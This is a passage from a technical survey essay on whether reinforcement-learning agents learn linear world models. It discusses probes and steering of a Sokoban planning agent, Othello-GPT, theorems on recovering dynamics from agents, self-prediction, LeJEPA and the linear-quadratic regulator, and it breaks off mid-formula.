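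The same kind of probe on the square's raw contents scores 0.25 and 0.23. This is a weak baseline, because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the contents of its square alone. With a 3 × 3 patch of squares as input, the baseline rises to 0.52 and 0.46, while the probes of the activations reach 0.95 and 0.89.

These labels describe the agent's own future. The input contains the current board, but researchers can fill in the labels only after the agent has finished the level. The probes therefore find a plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate with the extra computation, as we'd expect if the network was still improving its plan.

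This limits how much the result supports the linear-RL argument. A plan is much closer to an action than the state is, and the network had to compute the plan from the board, much as the network in the horn task had to compute 1.5 − p² from position. The plan can therefore be linearly coded even if the policy is a very complicated function of the board.

The plan is also linear only in certain variables. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's whole grid, and these beat the raw-input baseline by only a small margin. The probes for planned moves work like a map with an arrow on each square. Finding the second action means following the arrow on the agent's square and then reading the arrow on the square it leads to. A linear function can't do this, because the first arrow determines which arrow to read next.

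### Steering the Sokoban agent

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The unmodified agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector at the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates, with the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors:

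| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, plausibly because almost any vector added along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. For the agent's route at layer 3, the spread is so wide that at least one of the five sets must have worked on more than 60% of levels. Without this control, the 56.2% success rate for boxes at layer 1 would look like much stronger evidence than it is. The layer 3 results are convincing for both routes.

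The box probes are most accurate at layer 2, but the box interventions work best at layer 3. Another experiment shows more clearly that accurate probes don't guarantee control over the agent's behavior. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent by default pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor, cutting itself off from another box. It solves none of them unless it gets extra time to compute. Adding probe vectors for a better plan let it solve levels without the extra time. This is good evidence of control, because random damage is more likely to spoil play than improve it. But at layer 2, vectors for pushing the box out of the way did no better than random ones.

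In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC agent of their own on difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they raised the probe's score for the desired class to a chosen level α:

z′ = z + (w/‖w‖²) · max(0, α − w·z).

Taking the product of both sides with w shows that the new score is exactly α if the old one was lower, and unchanged otherwise. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Then they measured how often the agent's behaviour changed accordingly:

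| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The "best case" column is lenient because it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. The row for the next box shows that a good probe score can imply little about control.

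The 7.1% for agent moves is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues found, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, on levels with one clear alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the activations at the current square, and they suggest that those at other squares still encoded the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

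### How the Sokoban agent makes its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, explains where these plans come from. The group inspected all 96 channels of the network and found that individual channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. For example, some channels are active at squares from which a box will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the 40 after that, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

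The plan develops in five steps:

1. Filters on the input activate the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. The recurrent weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along a path, deleting it.
4. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, and the strongest one wins.
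5. Other channels pick out the planned move at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

The weights in the second step encode part of a transition model, since they activate the square that a move in a given direction would lead to. The finished plan is easy to read, but the search that produces it is nonlinear, because the fourth step approximately selects a maximum and the network's gates multiply activations by one another.

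Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing the channels' state from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut it by 41.3%.

They then compared edits to the channels with edits along probe directions. For box moves, the channel edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases and the probe edits in 82.5%. For agent moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The cart example has the same problem, since its activation is accurate but unused. The agent results support the conclusion much better than the box results, whose error margins overlap. Edits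 to the channels that hold the pooled next action succeeded in 99.7% of cases, but these channels feed the output directly, so their success is almost as trivial as finding a linear readout from the last hidden layer.

The account also predicts that the agent will fail on boards larger than those it trained on, because activations fade as a path gets longer and distant boxes and targets never connect. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 helps, as the account predicts. On one type of zigzag level, this change raises the largest board the network can solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. Larger factors can make the activations chaotic.

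In earlier work, the group replaced the output network (about 0.8 million parameters) with a logistic regression (135 parameters). The regression predicted the next action with 77.9% accuracy, and the agent could use it to play on larger boards. The policy is therefore fairly close to linear in the last layer's activations, by which point the network has already made the plan.

Twenty-one of the agent's channels have no label, and tiny changes to an obstacle can alter its plan for no apparent reason. The group also fit a linear model to predict each channel's activations from 17 features of the board and the agent's future moves. For box channels the correlation was 66.4%, so the model explained less than half of the variance, though they consider this a lower bound. Four more agents with different random starting weights developed similar channels, but all of them share an architecture whose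 memory has one cell per square, which makes it natural to store a plan as a map. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrent memory, but it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang's study of the Atari simulators IRIS and DIAMOND also combines probes with interventions, but its interventions are much less informative. Both networks learned by predicting frames, and the policies that train inside them are separate networks. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, which means gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang probed every layer on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. These are the best R² values for Breakout:

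| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so only the ball can provide evidence of a learned representation. In IRIS, the linear probe leaves 15% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position unexplained and the MLP leaves 9%. This is a 40% reduction in error, which is more than the "marginal" improvement Zhang describes. The comparison for DIAMOND mixes layers. Its MLP score of 0.91 comes from a late layer where the linear probe scores −0.27. At the network's bottleneck, where the linear probe does best, the gap between the two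 probes is only 0.04. DIAMOND therefore encodes the ball's position almost linearly at the bottleneck but strongly nonlinearly at the late layer.

Neither kind of probe recovers the ball's vertical position well. Both networks do better in Pong, where linear probes score 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND on ball position.

The raw-pixel control is weaker for the ball than it looks. When the ball is a bright dot on an empty background, a linear probe can find its horizontal position by summing pixel brightness weighted by horizontal position. The score of −1.31 therefore suggests that the probe overfitted thousands of pixels, in addition to any real difficulty in reading the position. Probes fitted to shuffled labels also seem to have overfitted, since they scored about −0.5 and a well-regularised probe would score close to 0. In IRIS, the part that compresses single frames already gives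 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02, so most of the linear code arises before the network predicts anything about the next frame.

Zhang shifted the layer 5 activations of IRIS along the probe directions in Breakout, then measured how much the predicted token distribution changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The correlation between this divergence and the size of the shift was at least 0.96 for every property, and Zhang concludes that the network uses the representations.

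These correlations can't support that conclusion. KL divergence is zero when there is no shift and is never negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly as α² along any direction that affects the output. For evenly spaced values of α starting from zero, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or about 0.97. We would therefore expect values like Zhang's from many arbitrary directions, and the paper reports no random directions for comparison. KL divergence also measures only how much the prediction changes. IRIS predicts images, so a direct test would be to shift the ball's coordinate to the right and check whether the ball appears further right in the next frame.

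Zhang found that a 40-unit shift along the paddle direction changed the output about 16 times as much as the same shift along a ball direction, and suggests that the network relies more on the paddle. But 40 units may correspond to a large change in the paddle's position and a small one in the ball's, so the two effects aren't comparable without a common scale.

In a separate test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random token. The token for the region with the score and bricks mattered most under all three replacements. The test shows which parts of the image affect the prediction, but not whether the network encodes them linearly.

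### Othello and the choice of variables

Othello-GPT is the standard example of a network with a linear code that researchers first mistook for a nonlinear one. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. The network learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without the board as input.

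Othello-GPT's developers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong in 20.4% of cases and MLP probes in only 1.7%. When the developers changed the activations until the MLP probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network therefore seemed to encode the board nonlinearly and to use that encoding to predict moves.

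Other researchers later found that the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let u be +1 if a piece belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The piece is black exactly when ut = +1. This product isn't a linear function of u and t, so a linear probe for colour fails when it has to cover both players' turns, but an MLP can learn it. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect.

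Linear interventions also worked. Reversing the activations along the direction for one square made the network predict legal moves for a board on which the piece on that square had changed owner, though the edits needed some tuning. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that the linear code for the opponent's pieces causally affects the network's moves, and that the strength of the effect depends on the layer and the model's complexity. The success of the earlier intervention through an MLP probe was therefore not evidence that the code was nonlinear.

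Whether a code counts as linear depends on which variables we ask about. Othello-GPT linearly encodes ownership, meaning whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, but not the piece's colour. The Sokoban agent linearly encodes the planned direction at each square, but not the planned action at each future step. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. The freedom to choose variables also makes the linear hypothesis harder to refute, because any quantity is linear in itself. The hypothesis has content only if the variables are simple and somebody could have picked them for reasons other than the probe's success. Ownership passes this test, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when we describe the board as "mine" and "yours".

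Legality is not linear even in those variables. Suppose the only pieces on any line through an empty square are the two immediately to its left and the two immediately to its right. A move there is legal if, on at least one side, the nearer piece is yours and the farther one is mine. Reading left to right, the move is legal in the rows "mine, yours, empty, mine, yours" and "yours, mine, empty, yours, mine", and illegal if all four pieces are mine or all four are yours. In both the legal pair and the illegal pair, each position is mine once and yours once. Any linear score therefore has the same average over both pairs, so it can't be high for both legal rows and low for both illegal ones. So Othello-GPT must use a nonlinear computation to get its predictions from its linear encoding of the board.

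## Theory of when training yields a world model, and a linear one

Probes and interventions show what particular networks have learned, while a theorem can cover every agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture. In the first two theorems below, a world model means the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These theorems do not address how a network encodes the probabilities. Other theorems address whether the encoding is linear.

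### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines the transition probabilities. They assume a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

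In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the cart's motor is unreliable, and a push to the right from rest at the origin works with an unknown probability P. The agent has to try this push 10 times, returning to rest at the origin in between. Its goal can be either that at most r pushes work or that more than r work. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it chose.

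If P = 0.7, there is a 65% chance that more than 6 of the 10 pushes work, and a 38% chance that more than 7 do. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than r" for every r up to 6, and on "at most r" from 7 onwards. By raising r from 0 until the choice switches, we can find the median number of successes, which is 7. The median is 7 only if P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes instead of 10, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

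An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices determine P less precisely. The theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 51 determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1, and so does an agent at depth 5,001 that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate. Long goals therefore matter more than a high success rate. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, the bound for the perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent's world model may assign the event zero probability.

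The bound is infinite at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in a single step, no procedure can use its policy to bound any transition probability.

They also tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n. The theorem's worst-case assumption therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

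The algorithm recovers the world model from the agent's behaviour, without using its activations, whereas Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple map from the activations to the model. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

Few of the agents in the earlier sections come close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. AlphaZero, the Sokoban agent and the maze agent each learned to pursue one kind of goal. The blind navigation agent could be sent to many places, but it saw only part of its environment, and it is unclear how the theorem would change under that condition. Agents that follow arbitrary instructions fit the assumptions better, but nobody has shown that they succeed at a guaranteed rate on goals with dozens of steps.

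### Recovering the dynamics from Q-values

An agent that learns values gives us more to work with than its choices. For a goal g with reward r_g, its Q-values should satisfy the Bellman equation

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · m_g(s′), where m_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′).

The sum is over all next states s′, γ is the discount factor, and V_g(s′) is the value of s′ for that goal. Q-learning uses samples from the environment to find the Q-values that satisfy this equation. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead hold the trained agent's Q-values fixed and search for the transition probabilities that satisfy the equation. They call this P-learning.

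Let M be the matrix of the numbers m_g(s′), with one row per goal and one column per state. For each state and action, the unknown probabilities form a vector P with one entry per state, and the equations for all goals become MP = Q. P-learning starts from a guess and repeatedly applies

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q),

where α is a small step size. If the columns of M are linearly independent, this converges to the only solution. Otherwise many world models fit the same Q-values, and the result depends partly on the initial guess.

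Each goal gives one equation, so in a stochastic environment we generally need about as many goals as states. If each action can lead to at most N states, 2N − 1 goals are enough. In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because we only have to find the state s′ whose m_g(s′) equals Q_g(s, a). This fails if two states have the same m_g, as happens with the cart's reward of −p². The states (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have the same reward and, under the stopping policy, the same value, so we can't tell from the Q-values which of the two an action leads to.

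Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on an agent that had learned to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a squared error of 0.57 times the variance of the true values, but the extracted world model had an error of only 0.00012 on the same scale. One plausible reason is that P-learning compares values only one step apart, while errors in the values accumulate over many steps. For example, at a discount of 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1.

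They then trained new policies inside the extracted model, including one to reach a target velocity. These policies were close to optimal in the real environment, although the agent's four goals all concerned position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This is a useful control because an extraction method that generated plausible dynamics without drawing on the agent would have worked equally well on bad agents.

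Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent had four positions as goals, and the other had four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, which could come from the extraction procedure rather than from the agents.

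P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions. It therefore doesn't cover agents that learn no Q-values, including many policy-gradient agents and most language models fine-tuned by RL. It also doesn't cover partially observed environments, and nobody has tested it in very large environments.

### Value equivalence and the Othello dispute

Both theorems depend on having many goals, or on knowing values that an agent with one goal might never need. Grimm and colleagues (2020) called two models of an environment value equivalent if they give the same results for a chosen set of policies and value functions. An agent with one reward gains nothing by distinguishing models that are equivalent for its purposes. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, takes advantage of this by planning with a learned model that only has to predict quantities relevant to planning, such as value.

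In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, people argued over what this means for interpretability. The discussion began with the observation that a version of the network that had learned to play well seemed to have a much worse world model than the one that had learned legal moves. One participant suggested fixing this by training a network on legal moves, then freezing it and training only some extra layers to play well. The linear-RL argument depends on this design, in which a policy is learned on top of a fixed representation of the world.

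A critic expected the proposal to fail in the limit of perfect training, because an optimal player can ignore any information about the board that doesn't affect its result, even if that information is available. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first turn, the optimal agent would press it and need no model of the rest of the game. Chess endgame databases are a real example, since they allow perfect play but contain no recognisable chess concepts.

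The reply was that practical training stops long before this limit. Many networks can also implement the same optimal policy, some with a world model and some with heuristics, so a result about the optimal policy doesn't determine which network training will find. The critic accepted much of this for large systems. A large pretrained model that learns to control a robot would probably keep most of its knowledge of the world. But a small, fast network distilled from it might lose whatever didn't affect reward, and a safety method that relied on the large model's concepts could then fail.

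I think the two sides were mostly answering different questions. The critic was right that a single reward doesn't require a full world model, and the other side was right that training can produce one anyway. For example, the Sokoban agent learned one task from reward, and its weights still encode part of a transition model. The original Othello observation doesn't settle either question, because even the version that played well learned by predicting moves in games between strong players, not from reward.

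The number of goals explains much of the remaining disagreement:

| What the agent gets right | What this determines about the transitions |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal choices for one-step goals | no bound on any probability |
| Optimal choices for one reward | possibly almost nothing, as with the button |
| All Q-values for one reward, deterministic environment | every transition, for almost every reward function |
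| All Q-values for one reward, stochastic environment | not enough in general |
| All Q-values for as many independent rewards as states | every probability, except in special cases |
| Near-optimal choices for long either-or goals | every probability, with an error that shrinks with depth |

The second and third rows are consistent because the third assumes correct Q-values for every state and action, while an agent that always presses the button only has to rank pressing it above the other actions. Ordinary Othello is one of the exceptions to the third row. A game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so a huge number of positions share the same value, and even perfect values would leave most of the rules undetermined.

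Letcher and colleagues construct environments in which knowing the Q-values of a single reward for every possible policy and discount factor is not enough to determine the transitions. An agent that has learned many different tasks in the same environment is therefore a better candidate for a full world model than an agent that has learned only one, however well it performs that task.

### Why performance can't guarantee a linear code

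None of these results implies that the world model is linear, and no theorem based on behaviour alone could. Suppose the cart's network has the latent state (p, v), and we replace it with (p, v + p³) and change the next layer so that it first subtracts p³. Every action and Q-value stays the same, so both extraction methods return the same transition probabilities, but a linear probe can no longer read the velocity exactly.

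P-learning solves a linear equation, MP = Q, whose unknown is a list with one probability per state. This is a one-hot code, in which every function of the state is linear, so the equation's linearity doesn't show how the network's activations encode anything.

A linear code must therefore come from something other than good performance. The obvious candidates are the training objective, the data and the architecture.

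### Self-prediction in RL training

Many RL methods train the network to predict as well as to earn reward. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare these methods by what information the encoder, the part of the network that computes the latent state z, has to keep. They distinguish three levels:

- Value: z determines the optimal Q-values.
- Self-prediction: z and the action determine the expected reward and the probability distribution of the next z.
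- Observation prediction: z and the action determine the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation, and z can be updated from the previous z, the action and the new observation.

Each level implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it. Ordinary model-free RL requires only the first. Methods such as DeepMDP, SPR and TD-MPC aim for the second, usually by penalizing wrong predictions of the next z.

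Predicting the next z is not enough by itself, because an encoder that always outputs the same constant predicts it perfectly. But Ni and colleagues prove that the combination of correct Q-values and self-prediction also determines the expected reward:

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. A model-free agent therefore needs only one extra loss term to learn a self-predictive code. In practice, methods often treat the target z′ as fixed during each update (a "stop-gradient"), so that the network can't reduce the loss simply by making the target easier to predict.

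Self-prediction rules out some poor codes. The code p + 2v is enough to stop the cart at the origin, but its next value is p + 3v + 2a, which can't be computed from p + 2v and the action. An agent with a self-prediction loss would need a richer code. But if the task is to stop anywhere, with a reward of −v², the velocity alone is enough, since it determines the reward and, with the action, its own next value. Self-prediction therefore requires a network to keep only the part of the state that matters for reward and for predicting that part, which may be less than the full state.

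Self-prediction doesn't force the code to be linear. The scrambled code (p, v + p³) contains the same information as (p, v), so a sufficiently flexible predictor can predict the next value of either code equally well. Real agents use self-prediction, but we need further restrictions to get a linear code from it.

### When the best code is linear

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, identifies one set of restrictions. LeJEPA trains an encoder without labels or rewards. One term of its loss trains the encoder to give similar codes to related observations, such as two frames of a video. A second term pushes the distribution of codes across all observations towards a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same code.

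In their theorem, the environment has n hidden variables s, which are independent and Gaussian. The second observation of each pair comes from

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how similar the pair is. The encoder sees only an unknown nonlinear rendering of s, such as an image. Let h(s) be the code it assigns. The theorem states that the average of ‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and that the encoder reaches this minimum only if h(s) = Rs, where R is a rotation or reflection. A linear probe of the best code therefore recovers every hidden variable exactly.

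This is because nonlinear features change faster. Each coordinate of the code has a variance of 1, so making the two codes similar means making each coordinate correlate with its own next value. At ρ = 0.9, a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, compared with 0.9² = 0.81 for a purely quadratic feature and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Mixing any nonlinear feature into the code lowers the correlation, so the best code is linear in the hidden variables.

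Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for environments whose hidden variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a deterministic step plus independent noise. Among these environments, only those with Gaussian variables make every optimal code linear. For other distributions, the slowest-changing feature of a variable is a nonlinear but monotonic function of it. A nonlinear probe could still recover the variable, but a linear one would lose accuracy.

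When the assumptions hold, the method works very well. In simulations with up to 1,024 hidden variables, a linear map recovered them with an R² above 0.999. Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on images of the Reacher arm, whose hidden variables are its two joint angles. They took pairs either from the Gaussian process above or from recorded episodes of an RL agent. These are the R² values of linear maps from the code to the joint angles:

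| Training pairs | First joint | Second joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 (both joints together) | |
| RL agent, 1 frame apart | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| RL agent, 8 frames apart | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| RL agent, 16 frames apart | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| RL agent, 64 frames apart | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise that the total R² on the agent's episodes never exceeded 0.5, but that number measures how well the angles predict the code. Linear decoding depends on how well the code predicts the angles, and those results are better, though still well below the Gaussian case. The agent's episodes break several assumptions at once. The angles aren't Gaussian, the two joints move at different speeds, and angles wrap around. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the non-Gaussian distribution alone.

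This is a problem for the linear-RL argument, because an agent's policy determines its data. A good policy takes the agent to a small, unusual part of the state space, very different from a Gaussian spread over all states. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something closer to a random walk. Given this theorem, we'd expect the encoder to learn a more linear code from broad exploration before RL than from the agent's own behaviour.

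The theorem's other conditions also rarely hold in RL. It requires the code to have exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, and it doesn't involve actions or reward. Most self-prediction losses use a learned predictor, which removes the pressure towards slow features. The theorem also can't explain Othello-GPT's linear board code, because the owner of a square takes only a few discrete values and so can't be Gaussian.

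### Linear dynamics from predicting actions

Another way to get a linear code is to require linear predictions. *Extracting Latent State Representations with Linear Dynamics from Rich Observations* (Frandsen and Ge, 2020) assumes that the environment has a hidden state h with linear dynamics, h′ = Ah + Bu, where u is the action. The observation x contains h along some unknown directions and arbitrary nonlinear functions of h, such as the redundant detail in an image, along all others.

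To find the directions that contain h, they take random actions from a random starting point and fit a linear model that predicts the latest action from the first observation, the last observation and the actions in between. For a single step, the answer is

u = B⁺x′ − B⁺Ax,

where B⁺ is the matrix that undoes B, and A and B now act on observations. The fitted weights therefore reveal the rows of B⁺ and B⁺A, which lie in the hidden subspace. Longer sequences add B⁺A², B⁺A³ and so on. Frandsen and Ge prove that the solution with the smallest weights recovers the whole subspace, under three main conditions:

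1. The nonlinear part of the observation is not perfectly correlated with any linear function of the hidden state.
2. No component of the action is redundant.
3. The rows of B⁺, B⁺A, B⁺A² and so on together cover every direction of the hidden state.

The third condition holds for almost all matrices A and B, but it fails for the cart. Each action changes the cart's velocity by exactly the value of the action, so the latest action equals the final velocity minus the initial velocity and the sum of the earlier actions. Position never helps to predict it. The method would therefore find the velocity and miss the position. The resulting code would have linear dynamics, but a policy that uses it could only stop the cart, not bring it to rest at the origin. If a spring pulled the cart towards the origin, the change in velocity would depend on position, and the method would find both.

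For images, a linear map from the pixels isn't enough, so Frandsen and Ge replace x with the output of a neural network and train the network on the same prediction task. If the error reaches exactly zero and longer sequences add no new directions, some linear projection of the network's output has linear dynamics, z′ = Az + Ba. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this projection contains the full state.

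The experiments used images of two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving a car up a hill. The network first learned to predict actions, without any reward. An RL algorithm then searched only for policies that were linear in the network's output. On the pendulum, after pretraining on more than 100,000 samples, a linear policy quickly did about as well as standard RL with access to the true state. With only 35,000 pretraining samples, the whole procedure needed around three times as many samples as standard RL on the true state. On the car task, the linear policies reached the top of the hill but earned less reward than agents given the true state.

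These are good results for linear policies on learned features, but the theorem explains them only loosely. Frandsen and Ge found the objective hard to optimise and did not expect to reach zero error in practice. Most RL agents don't train on this objective. Random actions also explore very little of a difficult environment, so the method would need a separate exploration strategy there.

### Linear memory for hidden states

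Architecture can make the dynamics linear by design. In a linear recurrent network, the new memory is a matrix times the old memory, plus a nonlinear function of the latest input. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* asks what such a memory can represent. In general, the logits w of the belief state follow

w′ = log(T exp(w)) + log-likelihood of the new observation,

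where T is the matrix of transition probabilities, and log and exp apply to each entry. The first term is nonlinear because several states can lead to the same next state, and their probabilities add. As in the simplest case described earlier, the update is linear when T only reorders the states. The exact construction also covers deterministic environments in which several states merge into one, if the input function receives the last few observations and the time step.

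If the environment departs from such rules with a small probability ε, an exact linear filter is no longer possible. The paper proposes an approximate one,

w′ = (1 − c)Πw + c · log-likelihood,

where Π is the reordering matrix and c is a small number that makes old evidence fade. Without fading, the filter would stay confident in the wrong state after an irregular transition. If c shrinks at the right rate as ε does, the filter's most likely state is wrong with a probability of order ε log(1/ε). This is the same rate as for the best nonlinear filter, provided that the observations distinguish the states over time.

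A linear memory can represent these filters, but training may not find them. The paper's RingWorld experiment suggests that it often doesn't. An agent moves around a ring of 12 positions, occasionally slips or overshoots, and receives only noisy signals from four beacons. A hand-built approximate filter with 12 numbers supported a strong policy, while a standard linear memory trained from scratch did worse even with 256. A trainable version of the approximate filter matched that larger memory with only 12 numbers, so part of the difficulty came from how the standard architecture sets up the problem.

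The best policy in the experiment used the exact belief probabilities, which come from a nonlinear filter and a softmax. When the policy network received the exact logits instead, training was slow and unreliable because the logits keep getting more negative. The logits were therefore a convenient representation for the dynamics but not for the policy, even though the policy was a two-layer nonlinear network.

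When the agent's actions affect the state, the reordering matrix also depends on the action. For example, moving clockwise and moving anticlockwise shift the logits in opposite directions around the ring. The memory then updates linearly for each fixed action, but its dynamics aren't linear in the sense of z′ = Az + Ba, which uses the same matrix A for every action.

Many simulated environments are nearly deterministic, so that condition is realistic. The size of the memory is a bigger obstacle, since the filters need one number for every possible state. Four boxes and a player have about 38 million possible arrangements on an empty 8 × 8 Sokoban board, while the three layers of the Sokoban agent store about 6,000 numbers. An agent in such an environment has to use a compressed code that exploits the structure of the state, and the theorem doesn't show that a linear memory can update such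 a code.

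## Whether a linear world has a linear best policy

Suppose an agent has learned a latent state that contains the full state of the environment and has linear dynamics, as the first step of the argument requires. According to the second step, the agent's policy is then close to a linear function of this latent state. We can expect this of a well-trained agent only if some linear policy is optimal or nearly optimal. Whether such a policy exists depends on the rewards and the available actions as well as on the dynamics.

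### Where the argument holds exactly

The argument holds exactly for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state x and the action u are vectors of real numbers, and the dynamics are x′ = Ax + Bu plus random noise. The agent tries to minimise the total of xᵀCx + uᵀRu over all steps, where C and R are fixed matrices. The best policy is u = −Kx for some fixed matrix K.

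A one-dimensional case shows why. Let x′ = x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step, and suppose that all costs from the next step onwards add up to P(x′)² for some number P. The agent then has to choose u to minimise

x² + u² + P(x + u)².

The derivative with respect to u is zero when 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so the best action is

u = −Kx, with K = P/(1 + P).

Substituting this action into the expression gives a total of (1 + P/(1 + P))x², which is again a number times x². With unlimited time ahead, that number must equal P. So P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0, which gives P ≈ 1.618 and K ≈ 0.618. An agent starting at x = 10 moves to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, and its total over all steps is about 162.

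The derivation works because minimising a quadratic function over u gives a u that is linear in x, and the minimum is again quadratic, so we can repeat the step. With a deadline, the policy is still linear, but K depends on the time left. K is 1/2 if only one more state counts after the action, 3/5 if two do, and 8/13 (about 0.615) if three do.

The same steps work for matrices. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula

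K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

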